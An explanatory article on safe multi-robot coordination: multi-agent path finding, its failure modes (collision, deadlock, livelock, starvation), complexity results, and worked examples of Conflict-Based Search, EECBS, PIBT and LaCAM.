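# Centralized planning and decentralized learning for the safe coordination of many autonomous agents

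## What safe coordination means and why it is hard

Multi-agent coordination is the problem of getting many autonomous agents to share a space or a stock of resources without blocking or damaging one another. Warehouse robots face it in aisles, cars at junctions, and software agents when several draw on the same files or budget. Designers can use a central planner, a program that tracks every agent and issues every move. Or they can give each agent its own policy, a rule that turns its observations into actions, and train that policy on data. Much of the theory concerns robots on a grid, where failures are easy to define exactly and count.

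### Two robots in a corridor

Take a corridor one robot wide, made of five cells numbered 1 to 5, with a side bay that opens off cell 3 and has room for one robot. Robot A starts in cell 1 and has to reach cell 5. Robot B starts in cell 5 and has to reach cell 1. In each time step a robot either waits or moves to a neighbouring cell. Here are four runs, with A's position first and B's second:

| Step | Collision | Deadlock | Livelock | Solution |
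|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 5 | 1, 5 | 1, 5 | 1, 5 |
| 1 | 2, 4 | 2, 4 | 2, 4 | 2, 4 |
| 2 | 3, 3 (crash) | 2, 3 | 1, 5 | 3, 4 |
| 3 | | 2, 3 | 2, 4 | bay, 3 |
| 4 | | 2, 3 | 1, 5 | 3, 2 |
| 5 | | 2, 3 | 2, 4 | 4, 1 |
| 6 | | 2, 3 | 1, 5 | 5, 1 |

In the collision run, both robots follow their shortest paths and meet in cell 3. In the deadlock run, they follow a more careful rule. Each robot advances whenever the cell ahead is free and never reverses, and B goes first when both aim for the same cell. B takes cell 3, A stays in cell 2, and each then waits for the cell the other occupies. The livelock comes from a rule meant as courtesy, under which a robot backs off one cell when it detects another within two cells ahead, and advances otherwise. Both robots repeatedly retreat, find the way clear, and advance again.

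In the last run, A pulls into the bay, B passes, and A drives on. B arrives after five steps and A after six. No plan does better, because one robot has to enter the bay, which adds two moves to its four, and the other cannot enter cell 3 until step 3, one step later than it could in an empty corridor. The mirror-image plan, in which B takes the bay, takes the same number of steps. Robots that choose separately must therefore choose between two equally good plans, and learned policies can do this badly, as Vyaltsev, Andreychuk and colleagues (2026) found in a similar corridor in *Decentralized Master-Mind*.

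### The formal problem

The general version of this puzzle is multi-agent path finding, or MAPF. Stern, Sturtevant and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Agent Pathfinding*, set out the definition that most of the field now uses. An instance consists of an undirected graph G = (V, E), whose vertices V are places and whose edges E are the direct moves between them, together with k agents. A function s gives each agent its start vertex and a function t gives each agent its goal vertex. Time runs in steps, and in each step an agent waits or crosses one edge. Write π_i[x] for the vertex that agent i occupies after x steps. A solution is a set of k paths, one per agent from start to goal, in which no two agents i and j ever produce

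- a vertex collision, π_i[x] = π_j[x], in which both occupy one vertex at the same time; or
- an edge collision, π_i[x+1] = π_j[x] and π_j[x+1] = π_i[x], in which they trade places across one edge.

If both robots in the deadlock run moved forward from cells 2 and 3, they would commit an edge collision: they would never share a cell, yet they would have to drive through each other. (Stern and colleagues call this a swapping conflict and mention that other authors say "edge conflict".)

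The answer depends on small modeling conventions. In the solution above, B enters cell 3 in the same step in which A leaves it. Most search-based work allows this, while work in the older pebble-motion tradition forbids it. Under the stricter rule, the best total for the corridor rises from 11 steps to 14. Most authors also assume that an agent stays on its goal after arriving and remains an obstacle to the other agents.

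Plans are mostly judged by their sum of costs, which is the total of the agents' arrival times, and their makespan, which is the arrival time of the last agent. The corridor plan has a sum of costs of 11 and a makespan of 6. If the two robots could pass through each other, these would be 8 and 4. A single plan cannot always minimize both measures, so an operator has to decide whether the average delivery matters more than the slowest one. *Optimal Multi-Robot Path Planning on Graphs* (Yu and LaValle, 2015) gives the example of an oval track on which three robots must all go clockwise or all go anticlockwise. When one stretch of the track is 20 units long, the clockwise plan has a sum of costs of 43 and a makespan of 21, while the anticlockwise plan has a sum of costs of 32 and a makespan of 24.

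In lifelong MAPF, which models settings such as warehouses, an agent that reaches its goal receives a new one, so planning never ends. The usual measure is therefore throughput, the number of tasks the fleet finishes per unit of time.

This definition treats agents as points on a graph that complete every move in exactly one step. Real robots slip and brake late. If A took one step longer than planned to clear cell 3, B would run into it, even though the plan is valid. Stern and colleagues describe a stricter requirement, k-robustness, under which the plan stays free of collisions even if agents fall up to k steps behind (here k is a number of steps, not of agents). A proof about the graph applies to real robots only to the extent that such margins, or a controller that enforces the plan's order of movement, ensure that the graph describes them fairly.

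### A fleet that stops is still a failure

Two terms from the study of concurrent computer programs separate the failures in the table. A safety property guarantees that something bad, such as a collision, never happens. A liveness property guarantees that something good, such as arrival at the goal, eventually happens. A single collision disproves a claim of safety, but no finite log can disprove the claim that robot A will eventually arrive, because A might arrive after the log ends. Experimenters therefore set a time limit. Vyaltsev and colleagues, for instance, count an instance as solved only if every agent reaches its goal within a fixed horizon. This makes the result measurable, but the success rate does not distinguish timed-out runs that were deadlocked from those that were merely slow.

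If every agent on a graph waits, no vertex or edge collision can occur, whatever the configuration (the positions of all agents at one moment). A controller that only issues "wait" commands therefore always satisfies the safety property, but no agent makes progress. An evaluation that counts only collisions would still give this controller the best possible score. This matters in practice because stopping is the natural fallback for a robot in doubt, and each stop trades a possible safety failure for a possible liveness failure. Outside this graph model, stopping can itself be unsafe, as when a car stops in a live traffic lane.

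Liveness fails in several ways. One is deadlock, in which agents wait for one another in a circle and none can proceed. Whether agents are deadlocked depends on their rules as well as their positions. With A in cell 2 and B in cell 3, B could back into the bay if the rules didn't ban leaving the forward path. A planner that could see both robots and use that move would clear the jam in a few steps. Without the bay, no planner could get the robots past each other.

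In a livelock, agents keep moving or acting but repeat themselves without progress. It is harder to spot than a deadlock because the agents are still active. Two robots on six cells have 6 × 5 = 30 possible configurations, so any run of 30 steps revisits at least one of them. If the robots have no memory and no randomness, everything since the first visit will then repeat forever. *PSPACE-Completeness of Multi-Agent Path Finding for Large Agents* (Zhang, Kamiyama and Yoshiwatari, 2026) uses the general form of this count: k agents on a graph have at most |V|^k configurations, so a longer sequence of moves must contain a loop. This bound is useless as an alarm for a real fleet because it is 10^300 steps for 100 robots on 1,000 cells.

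Starvation requires more than two robots. Suppose A has pulled into the bay, new robots keep entering the corridor from the right, and through traffic always has priority over a robot leaving the bay. Then A waits indefinitely while the other robots make progress. Throughput still looks healthy, and so does the average delivery time, which includes only finished deliveries and therefore excludes A's.

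Finally, completeness is a property of the planning algorithm. An algorithm is complete if it finds a solution whenever one exists; some definitions also require it to report when none exists. In the case of the bricked-up corridor, a search that ran forever would meet only the weaker definition, and the operator would never learn that the job was impossible. Even the stronger definition sets no time limit, so a fleet with a complete planner still has a liveness problem if it stands idle for an hour while the planner computes.

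### Who decides, and by what method

The terms "central planning" and "decentralized learning" combine answers to two separate questions, who decides the agents' moves and where the decision rule comes from, though people often treat them as two ends of one scale. Control is centralized if one process sees the whole fleet and decides every agent's moves, and decentralized if each agent decides its own. In *Where Paths Collide*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) write the decentralized case as a_i(t) = δ_i(Ω_i(t)), meaning that the action of agent i at time t depends only on the local information Ω_i it has at that time. Under either kind of control, an engineer can write the decision rule as a search procedure or a fixed set of priorities, or a training process can fit it to examples and rewards.

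Coordination methods can be centralized or decentralized, and planned or learned, and all four combinations exist. Conflict-Based Search is centralized and planned, with one program searching for an optimal set of paths. PIBT is a hand-written rule in which agents settle each step locally by priority. Robots could run it in a decentralized way by exchanging messages with their neighbours, but in practice one program usually computes it for all of them. PRIMAL is decentralized and learned, with a neural network on board each robot. DiffLNS is centralized and learned, since its network refines the moves of all agents together before a conventional search repairs the remaining collisions. RAILGUN is also centralized and learned, and its network takes in the whole map at once.

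A comparison between Conflict-Based Search and PRIMAL therefore changes two things at once. If the learned fleet jams, we can't tell whether the cause is each robot's narrow view or the training. (The deadlock and the livelock in the corridor both came from hand-written rules, without any learning.) Differences in scale make the methods even harder to compare. Wang and colleagues reviewed the experiments in more than 200 papers and found that researchers typically tested classical methods with 1,000 agents or more on the larger maps, and learned methods mostly with 10 to 100. Newer learned systems run far larger fleets, but much of the older evidence compares methods that had not been tested with similar numbers of agents.

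The distinction between centralized and decentralized methods is also less clear in training. Many of the decentralized policies that Vyaltsev and colleagues review learned by imitating the solutions of search-based planners, so central planning shaped their behaviour even though no central planner is present when the robots drive.

### How the number of choices grows

On a grid, each robot has at most five options per step: wait, or move up, down, left or right. One hundred robots therefore have up to 5^100 joint actions per step, about 8 × 10^69, and each additional robot multiplies this maximum by five. McManamon and Yu (2026), in *Makespan Bounds for Synchronous Pebble Motion on Graphs*, count options the same way on any graph, where an agent at a vertex with d neighbours has d + 1 options.

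Coordination is hard because robots need the same space at the same time, not simply because there are too many joint actions to list one by one. A hundred robots in a hundred separate rooms also have 5^100 joint actions, but a hundred small searches would solve the problem. When robots do share space, theoretical results show how hard the problem can become for three different questions: whether any solution exists, which solution is optimal, and what agents should do when each sees only part of the scene.

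### Whether a solution exists

This question is easy in the sense that a computer can answer it in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the graph. *Coordinating Pebble Motion on Graphs* (Kornhauser, Miller and Spirakis, 1984) proved this while studying memory management in distributed computers. It modelled the problem as numbered pebbles that move one at a time to an adjacent empty vertex, as in the sliding 15-puzzle. Every such sequence of moves is also a valid MAPF plan in which one agent moves at each step and the others wait. The only manoeuvre the pebble model leaves out is a full ring of robots turning together with no gap, and *Pebble Motion on Graphs with Rotations* (Yu and Rus, 2012) covers that case.

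*A Linear Time Algorithm for the Feasibility of Pebble Motion on Graphs* (Yu, 2013) later reduced the test's running time to be proportional to the number of vertices plus edges. Its proof also contains a rule that a warehouse designer could use directly. If the floor stays connected after any one edge is removed, is more than a single ring, and has at least two empty vertices, then the robots can move from any arrangement to any other. An ordinary grid of aisles easily meets this condition, but the corridor with its bay fails it because removing any edge splits the corridor. In such layouts, long passages with too few gaps can make some goals permanently unreachable.

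Even when a solution exists, it may take many moves. The 1984 work showed that a solvable instance on N vertices never needs more than on the order of N³ moves, and that some instances need that many (recounted in Nakamigawa and Sakuma, 2025, *Structural Origins of Cubic Complexity in Pebble Motion*). Solutions can still be long when robots move simultaneously, and their length depends at least as much on the layout of the floor as on the number of robots. McManamon and Yu consider a ring with a robot on every vertex, where only rotations are possible, so 100 robots can reach just 100 of their 100! arrangements. Adding a single shortcut that skips one vertex makes every arrangement reachable, but some take at least 825 rounds. On random graphs with three edges per vertex, by contrast, the worst case almost always grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of robots.

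The easy answer also depends on treating robots as points. Zhang and colleagues modelled them as disks that can bump into a neighbour standing on a different vertex, and proved that deciding whether a solution exists is then PSPACE-complete, among the hardest problems solvable with polynomial memory. Their construction places vertices closer together than the width of a robot. A fleet operator can avoid this by spacing the grid widely enough. Yu and LaValle note that on a grid with unit spacing, robots with a radius of up to √2/4 (about 0.35) can collide only in the two ways listed in the MAPF definition.

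### Finding the cheapest solution

Surynek (2010), in *An Optimization Variant of Multi-Robot Path Planning Is Intractable*, sketched a proof that minimizing the makespan is NP-hard. Yu and LaValle (2013), in *Structure and Intractability of Optimal Multi-Robot Path Planning on Graphs*, extended the result to other measures, including the sum of costs. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any NP-hard problem, and most researchers expect that none exists.

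In the later, longer version of their paper, Yu and LaValle prove that minimizing the sum of costs is hard by turning 3SAT, a standard logic puzzle, into robot traffic. The puzzle has n variables, each true or false, and m clauses. Each clause lists three conditions on the variables and holds if at least one is met, and the task is to make every clause hold at once. For each variable, Yu and LaValle lay two parallel tracks and place a robot that must cross from left to right, so that its choice of track stands for true or false. For each clause, they add a robot that must travel leftward and can enter only the three tracks that match its conditions. Every robot must arrive in m + 2 steps, which leaves no time to wait. A clause robot can get through only if one of its tracks has no oncoming traffic, which happens exactly when the variables satisfy that clause. With four variables and three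 clauses, there are seven robots, and a total of 35 steps is possible if and only if the puzzle has a solution. A fast method for finding plans with the lowest sum of costs would therefore also solve 3SAT fast.

Robots that use the same track in opposite directions make the planning problem hard. Yu (2015), in *Intractability of Optimal Multi-Robot Path Planning on Planar Graphs*, proved that finding an optimal plan stays hard on maps without crossing edges, and suggested building highways and flyovers to keep opposing streams apart. However, one-way lanes turn the floor into a directed graph, and Nebel (2019), in *On the Computational Complexity of Multi-Agent Pathfinding on Directed Graphs*, proved that on directed graphs in general, even deciding whether a plan exists is NP-hard. This can be decided in polynomial time if every place is reachable from every other along the one-way lanes,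 so a designer who adds such lanes should check that they meet this condition.

Coordination is hard even on simple maps. *Tree-MAPF* (Koyfman, Atzmon and colleagues, 2026) proves that minimizing the sum of costs is NP-hard on trees, which are graphs without loops, where bottlenecks are the only source of difficulty. *Hardness of Multi-Agent Path Finding on Trees* (Geft, 2026) proves the same for a set of paths that meet at one junction. The corridor with its bay is a small example of such a graph. The problem becomes easy if any robot may fill any goal. In the corridor, no robot would then need to move, since both ends are already occupied. But Geft's proof covers fleets with just two kinds of robot, so the problem is hard again as soon as the fleet is mixed.

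For a working fleet, these results mean that no known planner is guaranteed to find an optimal plan quickly on every map, though it may still be fast on the problems the fleet faces. *Empirical Hardness in Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (Ren, Ewing and colleagues, 2025) reports that optimal algorithms often solve realistic instances fairly quickly, that poorly connected maps tend to be harder, and that solving times can differ greatly between instances with the same map and number of agents. An operator can also accept a suboptimal plan, though *Inapproximability of Optimal Multi-Agent Pathfinding Problems* (Tan and Grastien, 2025) shows that there are limits to how closely a fast method can approximate the optimum. None of these results affects safety, because a suboptimal plan is as free of collisions as an optimal one.

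### Deciding with a partial view

The third question concerns agents that each see only part of the scene. The standard model is the decentralized partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. At each step, every agent receives its own observation and picks an action based on what it has observed so far. The joint action changes the state of the world, with some randomness, and earns the team a common reward. The task is to find a policy for each agent so that together they maximize the expected total reward over a fixed number of steps. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (a conference paper, with a journal version in 2002) that this is NEXP-complete even for two agents. NEXP is the class of problems whose solutions may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check. The task therefore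 provably has no polynomial-time algorithm, which is only conjectured for NP-hard problems in general.

Their proof uses a guessing game. The environment picks two squares of a huge board and shows one to each agent. Without communicating, each agent names a tile for its square, and the team avoids a penalty only if the two tiles could belong to one correct tiling of the whole board. The agents can be sure of avoiding the penalty only if their policies encode the same complete tiling. Eighty steps are enough to pick two squares from a board of about a million by a million, so a short problem description can require an enormous joint policy.

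The fair comparison for this result is with a single decision-maker who also sees only part of the world. That problem is PSPACE-complete, which is also hard, though probably less so. Comparing the result with the NP-hardness of MAPF would overstate how much easier central control is, because MAPF has no uncertainty and a Dec-POMDP does. If the agents could share every observation instantly and freely, they would amount to a single decision-maker, so the extra difficulty comes from limits on communication. This difficulty lies in computing the policies. Bernstein and colleagues study centralized planning for distributed agents, in which the policies are computed beforehand and each agent then only follows its own.

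Some special cases are easier. According to *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011), the problem is only NP-complete if the agents' observations jointly determine the state and no agent's actions affect another agent's state or observations. Robots in distant aisles nearly meet these conditions, but two robots at the mouth of the same corridor do not, because whether A can enter cell 3 depends on what B does in the same step.

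## Conflict-Based Search: a central planner that finds the cheapest plan

Conflict-Based Search, or CBS, is a centralized planner for MAPF that returns a plan with the lowest possible sum of costs. Most earlier optimal planners treated the whole fleet as one joint agent, so the number of possible moves multiplied with every robot added. CBS, described in *Conflict-based search for optimal multi-agent pathfinding* (Sharon, Stern and colleagues, 2015), instead plans a path for each robot while ignoring the others, looks for collisions among the paths, and replans one robot at a time until no collisions remain.

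### A crossing on nine cells

Take a 3 × 3 grid. Call the centre cell C and the middle cells of the four sides N, E, S and W. Robot A has to cross from W to E, and robot B from N to S. CBS works as follows:

1. Find a shortest path for each robot alone. A gets W, C, E and B gets N, C, S, at a cost of two steps each. These paths, together with an empty list of constraints, form the root of a tree.
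2. Take the cheapest node that is still open and compare its paths step by step. If they never collide, return them as the plan. In the root, both robots are in C at time 1.
3. Split the node into two children. One child receives the constraint (A, C, 1), which bars A from C at time 1, and the other receives (B, C, 1). Both also inherit every constraint of their parent.
4. In each child, replan only the robot with the new constraint, still ignoring the other robot. Then return to step 2.

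| Node | Constraint | A's path | B's path | Cost | First collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root | none | W, C, E | N, C, S | 4 | C at time 1 |
| Left child | (A, C, 1) | W, W, C, E | N, C, S | 5 | none |
| Right child | (B, C, 1) | W, C, E | N, N, C, S | 5 | none |

In the left child, A waits one step at W, because the way round through a corner would take four steps instead of three. The two children tie at 5, so the search takes either one, finds no collision and returns it. (For an edge collision, the constraint bars a robot from crossing that edge in that direction at that time.)

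Each replanning step is an ordinary single-agent search over pairs of cell and time step, which takes little computation. Sharon and colleagues give a small example in which two agents each choose among m cells on the way to a shared junction. A joint search has to examine m² + 3 configurations to find the best plan (10,003 when m = 100), while CBS examines 2m + 14 single-agent states (214 when m = 100).

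### Why the plan is optimal, and when the search never ends

Conflict-Based Search is optimal partly because splitting a node never rules out a valid plan. A and B cannot both be in C at time 1 in a valid plan, so every valid plan obeys at least one of the two new constraints and remains available under some open node. A node's cost is also a lower bound on the cost of every valid plan beneath it, because its paths are the shortest that its constraints allow and removing collisions cannot shorten them. When the cheapest open node has no collisions, its plan is therefore optimal, since no other open node can lead to a cheaper one.

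The search also ends if a solution exists. In a node of cost c, every agent has reached its goal by time c and stays there, so no new collision can occur later. Each cost therefore allows only finitely many constraints, and so finitely many nodes. A child never has a lower cost than its parent, so the search works through the lower-cost nodes and reaches the optimal cost after a finite number of splits.

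An unsolvable instance has no solution cost at which the search can stop. For example, if two robots have to swap ends of a corridor without a passing bay, each constraint delays one of them a little and moves the collision to another place or time, so the tree grows forever. CBS is therefore complete only in the weaker sense that it finds a plan if one exists. Sharon and colleagues recommend running Yu and Rus's solvability test first.

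Even on solvable instances, the guarantee gives no useful time limit. In the worst case, CBS may expand up to 2^(|V| × C*) nodes, where C* is the optimal cost. For the crossing, this bound is 2^45, or about 35 trillion, although the actual tree has three nodes. How close a real instance comes to this bound depends on how its robots' planned paths collide.

### Why the tree explodes

A constraint bars a robot from one cell at one moment. That is enough to resolve the crossing, where one robot only has to wait a single step, but not a head-on meeting in a long corridor. In *Pairwise Symmetry Reasoning for Multi-Agent Path Finding Search*, Li, Harabor and colleagues (2021) describe a corridor of length 3, where one robot has to wait four steps for the other to come out. Each split adds only one step of waiting, and the robot can take that step in several places that still lead to a collision.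 The tree needs four levels and sixteen leaves, two of which hold an optimal plan. The number of expanded nodes grows as 2^(k+1) for a corridor of length k, so a corridor of length 20 would take about two million nodes for just two robots.

Open floor slows the search for a different reason. Two robots that cross an open area diagonally have many shortest paths, which differ only in the order of their moves right and down. If every pair of these paths collides, the search has to rule out the combinations before it can return a plan in which one robot waits.

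Adding robots multiplies the search effort. Li and colleagues show this with a robot that has parked on its goal and blocks another robot. With 50 cells between the moving robot's start and that goal, CBS expands 50 nodes. With two separate copies of the scene, four robots in all, it expands 750. The two pairs never meet, but CBS plans for both in the same search tree, so it combines the unfinished branches of one pair with those of the other.

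Sharon and colleagues had concluded, from a comparison with other optimal planners, that CBS does well at bottlenecks and poorly in open space. Because that conclusion is relative, it need not contradict the corridor result. On three maps from the video game *Dragon Age: Origins*, CBS ranked first on the map with the most corridors and last on the most open one, but it struggled on all three. With five minutes per instance, basic CBS solved fewer than 70% of instances with 35 agents on the open map, 25 on the mixed map and 20 on the map with the most corridors.

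Their own remedy was to merge two agents into a joint agent once the pair had collided more than a set number of times during the search. With 35 agents on the open map and a threshold of ten, the average time fell from more than 50 seconds to about 5. Merging brings back joint search, but only for agents that collide repeatedly.

### Settling a whole corridor in one split

Symmetry reasoning keeps the search optimal but replaces the narrow constraints with wider ones. Suppose A and B meet in a corridor of length k with no way around it. Let t_A and t_B be the earliest times at which each could reach its exit at the far end. If A goes first, B cannot enter before t_A + 1, so one child bars B from its exit until t_A + 1 + k. The other child covers the case where B goes first and bars A from its exit until t_B + 1 + k. In the corridor of length 3, both robots could reach their exits at time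 4, so each child bars one of them from its exit until time 8. That robot waits outside for four steps, and this single split replaces the sixteen-leaf tree.

Such a split, like the ordinary one, is safe if no collision-free pair of paths violates both constraints. Li and colleagues prove that this condition holds for their corridor constraints and for a similar rule in open areas, which bars one robot from a whole edge of the contested area at the times when it would normally leave. For a robot that parks at its goal, they branch on whether it arrives before or after the other robot passes. In the first branch, its goal becomes an obstacle to all other robots.

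They tested the result against CBSH, an already improved version of CBS, with one minute per instance. The table gives the largest number of agents at which each version still solved every instance:

| Map (2021 results) | CBSH | CBSH with symmetry reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| City | 3 | 89 |
| Warehouse | 17 | 84 |
| Empty grid | 18 | 82 |
| Random obstacles | 35 | 47 |
| Rooms | 10 | 27 |
| Maze | 2 | 2 |

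The count ends at the first failure, which partly explains the very low figures for CBSH. In a separate test on 1,200 instances, the share solved rose from 39% to 74%. The method stops helping on the maze. The planner expanded only about 30 nodes there within the time limit, compared with about 26,000 on the random map, so the single-robot searches were probably the bottleneck. Paths through a maze are very long, and proving that a robot has no path takes even longer than finding one.

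### Accepting a slightly dearer plan

Much of the remaining work is proving that no lower-cost plan exists. A bounded-suboptimal planner only has to prove a weaker bound. The user picks a factor w, and the planner returns a plan whose cost is at most w times the optimum. With w = 1.02, the cost is at most 2% above the optimum.

Enhanced CBS (ECBS), published in 2014, uses this slack in two places. Among all nodes whose cost is within w times the best known lower bound, it expands the one with the fewest collisions rather than the lowest-cost one. Its single-robot search may also return a path up to w times as long as necessary if that path collides with fewer other robots. In the crossing with w = 1.5, the second robot may take three steps instead of two, so it waits straight away and the root already holds a valid plan of cost 5.

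Li, Ruml and Koenig (2020) show in *EECBS* that ECBS can get stuck in one part of the search tree. Nodes with few collisions usually lie deep in the tree, where many constraints have already raised the cost. The search follows one branch until it hits the cost limit, steps back to a neighbouring node, and hits the limit again. In their example, it was still stuck after 5,000 expansions. The lower bound hardly rose, so neither did the limit.

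Their replacement, Explicit Estimation CBS (EECBS), estimates what a finished plan under each node would cost. During the search, it learns how much resolving a collision tends to add to the cost, and multiplies this by the number of collisions left. The estimate may be wrong, so it only guides the order of the search. The planner may expand a promising node only if the node's cost is at most w times the proven lower bound. If no promising node qualifies, the planner expands the node with the lowest bound, which can raise this limit.

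The experiments covered 2,000 runs on a 32 × 32 map with random obstacles, with 45 to 150 agents, values of w from 1.02 to 1.20, and a time limit of one minute per run. ECBS solved 1,081 runs, or 54%. EECBS, with symmetry reasoning and three other improvements, solved 1,525, or 76%, including every run that ECBS solved. On the runs that both solved, EECBS's plans took slightly fewer steps on average (1,958 against 1,967). On a larger map, accepting plans up to 2% worse than the optimum let EECBS handle up to 1,000 agents in a minute, about five times as many as the best optimal planners of 2020, which managed at most 200.

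Other planners have since overtaken the CBS family in speed and scale by dropping the cost bound as well. *PRIMAL3* (He, Duhan et al., 2026) describes two lines of work. MAPF-LNS2 starts from a plan that may contain collisions and repeatedly replans small groups of agents to remove them. LaCAM searches over configurations of the whole fleet and now sets the practical standard for one-shot problems. He, Duhan and colleagues still consider CBS and its variants indispensable where an operator needs a formal guarantee on cost.

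### What a central plan assumes

A plan returned by CBS rules out collision, deadlock and livelock within the model, because it lists every move until the last robot arrives. The planner itself can fail by running out of time or memory while the robots stand idle. The guarantee applies to the real fleet only if four assumptions hold, and the crossing illustrates the role of each.

- The map is known. The planner has every obstacle, start and goal in front of it before it begins. If someone has left a box in C, both children in the crossing are worthless, although the search will report them as optimal.
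- Steps are synchronized. Every move takes one time step, and all robots start it together. *Conflict-Based Search for Multi Agent Path Finding with Asynchronous Actions* (2026) relaxes this for robots whose moves take different lengths of time, with constraints that cover intervals instead of single moments. The change is delicate: the paper includes a case in which its method generates an invalid constraint, and repairs it by adding intermediate vertices to the longer edges.
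- Execution is exact. As in the corridor, one late step can cause a collision, because in the left child A enters C just as B leaves. He and colleagues note that CBS, ECBS and EECBS all compute the full plan before anyone moves, so a deviation may force costly replanning. Newer closed-loop versions plan over a limited horizon and update the plan as the robots move.
- Agents obey. Sharon and colleagues assume a fully cooperative fleet under one controller. Suppose instead that each robot picks one of the two optimal plans for itself. If A follows the right child and B the left, neither waits and they collide in C at time 1. If A follows the left child and B the right, both wait and they collide there at time 2.

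## PIBT and LaCAM: a fast one-step rule and the search that completes it

Conflict-Based Search plans every route to its end before any robot moves. Priority Inheritance with Backtracking, or PIBT, plans one time step for the whole fleet, lets the robots move, then plans the next. Okumura, Machida and colleagues designed it for warehouses, where new goals keep arriving and a long plan soon goes out of date (*Priority Inheritance with Backtracking for Iterative Multi-agent Path Finding*, 2019). PIBT is neither optimal nor complete, but it is very fast. On an ordinary laptop, it took at most five seconds to bring 1,000 agents to their goals on a grid of 43,151 cells, at less than 1.5 times the optimal cost on average.

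### Three robots on a ring

At the start of each step, PIBT adds one to the priority of every robot that is away from its goal. A robot at its goal drops back to its own fixed starting value between 0 and 1. The robots then choose their next cells in order of priority:

1. The robot ranks its own cell and the neighbouring cells by distance to its goal. It claims the best one that causes no collision with the moves already chosen.
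2. If a robot that has not yet chosen stands in that cell, it inherits the claimant's priority and chooses next. It may push a third robot in the same way.
3. If the pushed robot finds a cell, both moves stand. If it finds none, it stays where it is, and the first robot has to try its next-best cell. This is the backtracking.

Robots A, B and C start in cells 1, 4 and 2 of a six-cell ring numbered clockwise. A has the highest priority, then B, then C. If they simply chose in that order, A would take cell 2 and B would take cell 3. C would then be stuck, because both of those cells would be taken and moving to cell 1 would mean swapping places with A, which is an edge collision. With priority inheritance, C chooses straight after A and takes cell 3, so B has to wait.

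| Step | A (goal 2) | B (goal 3) | C (goal 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 (at goal) | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 (at goal) | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 (at goal) | 1 (at goal) |

After step 1, A drops to the lowest priority. B claims cell 3 and pushes C, which pushes A back to cell 1. In step 3, C has waited longest, so it pushes A to cell 6. All three robots have now visited their goals.

### What the theorem guarantees

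Okumura and colleagues prove that every agent reaches its goal in finite time, regardless of the number of agents, if every pair of adjacent vertices lies on a simple cycle (a loop that passes through no vertex twice). *Enhancing PIBT via Multi-Action Operations* (2025) specifies that the loop must have at least three vertices.

The loop gives the robots in the way somewhere to go. In the worst case they all shift round it, and the last one enters the cell that the top-priority robot is leaving. The top-priority robot therefore gets one cell closer to its goal every step. When it arrives, it drops to the lowest priority, so each robot gets a turn at top priority, as *Loosely Synchronized Rule-Based Planning for Multi-Agent Path Finding with Asynchronous Actions* (2024) explains. This gives a time limit of the number of robots times the greatest distance between any two cells, which for the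 ring is 3 × 3 = 9 steps.

The theorem does not guarantee that the robots are ever at their goals together. No planner could achieve this on the ring, because the robots cannot overtake and their clockwise order is always A, C, B, while the goals require A, B, C. Under PIBT, each robot still reaches its goal, and from step 3 on it does so in every repeat of a four-step cycle. That is enough for delivery robots that leave again after dropping off their load. But it does not solve the one-shot MAPF problem, in which all robots must end up on their goals, so PIBT counts as incomplete.

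The theorem also assumes that a pushed robot can clear its cell at once. A robot that has to turn first may still be there at the next step, as *Scalable Iterative Multi-Agent Path Finding under Turn Constraints* (2026) points out. In *From Gridworlds to Warehouses*, Nagai and Okumura (2026) measured the effect with simulated robots that need time to turn, speed up and brake. On a 64 × 64 map with random obstacles, unmodified PIBT solved 76% of instances with 5 robots, 20% with 10 and none with 20. A version that chose among six-step paths solved all of these instances.

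### A livelock in a dead end

Dead ends violate the theorem's condition. In the first section's example of a corridor with a side bay, A has the higher priority and pushes B back into cell 5, where B has no way out. A then waits in cell 4 forever.

A slightly different layout produces a livelock. The corridor has four cells and is closed at cell 1 and open at cell 4 onto a cross aisle with one cell on either side. A and B stand next to each other and need to trade places.

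| Step | A (goal 3) | B (goal 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 (at goal) | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 (at goal) |
| 4 | 2 | 3 |

A pushes B towards the exit and reaches its goal, which drops A's priority. B then pushes A back through the corridor until B reaches its own goal, and the cycle repeats. The robots could solve the problem in five steps by driving out, changing their order in the cross aisle and driving back in. PIBT never finds this plan because it would have to move a robot away from its goal when no other robot is pushing it.

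*Improving LaCAM for Scalable Eventually Optimal Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (Okumura, 2023) describes the same kind of failure and traces it to the rule that robots away from their goals go first. The one-step horizon makes the problem worse. *Planning over MAPF Agent Dependencies via Multi-Dependency PIBT* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that when two robots enter a corridor from opposite ends, the lower-priority one starts to back out only once they meet.

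### LaCAM: a search that remembers

LaCAM, short for lazy constraints addition search, uses PIBT as a component of a larger search. Okumura (2022), in *LaCAM*, treats every configuration of the fleet as one node in a huge graph, so that a plan is a path from the start configuration to the goal configuration. A conventional search would list all successors of a node before moving on, which is hopeless for a large fleet. LaCAM generates them one at a time:

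1. Look at the configuration on top of the stack. If it is the goal, trace the path back to the start and return it.
2. Take the next constraint from that configuration's queue, and call PIBT for a successor that obeys it. The first constraint is empty, so PIBT can choose freely.
3. If the successor is new, record it in a table of visited configurations and put it on top of the stack. If it is already in the table, or PIBT found none, add nothing.
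4. Return to step 1. A configuration leaves the stack only when its queue is empty.

The early constraints fix the next cell of one robot, later ones fix the next cells of two robots, and so on until a constraint fixes the next cell of every robot. The queue therefore covers every possible successor, but if PIBT's suggestions are good, the search uses very little of the queue.

In the dead-end corridor, the first call to PIBT moves A and B to cells 3 and 4. The second call returns them to cells 2 and 3, the start configuration, which is already in the table. LaCAM therefore continues from the configuration with A in 3 and B in 4 and tries constraints on B's next cell. One of these sends B into a side cell of the cross aisle, which PIBT alone would never do, and from there the search can find a way for A and B to swap order.

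This memory makes LaCAM complete, even though PIBT alone is not. The number of configurations is finite, and each enters the table only once and stays on the stack until the search has tried all its successors. The search therefore either finds the goal or visits every configuration reachable from the start and reports that no solution exists. This is the stronger sense of completeness, which Conflict-Based Search lacks.

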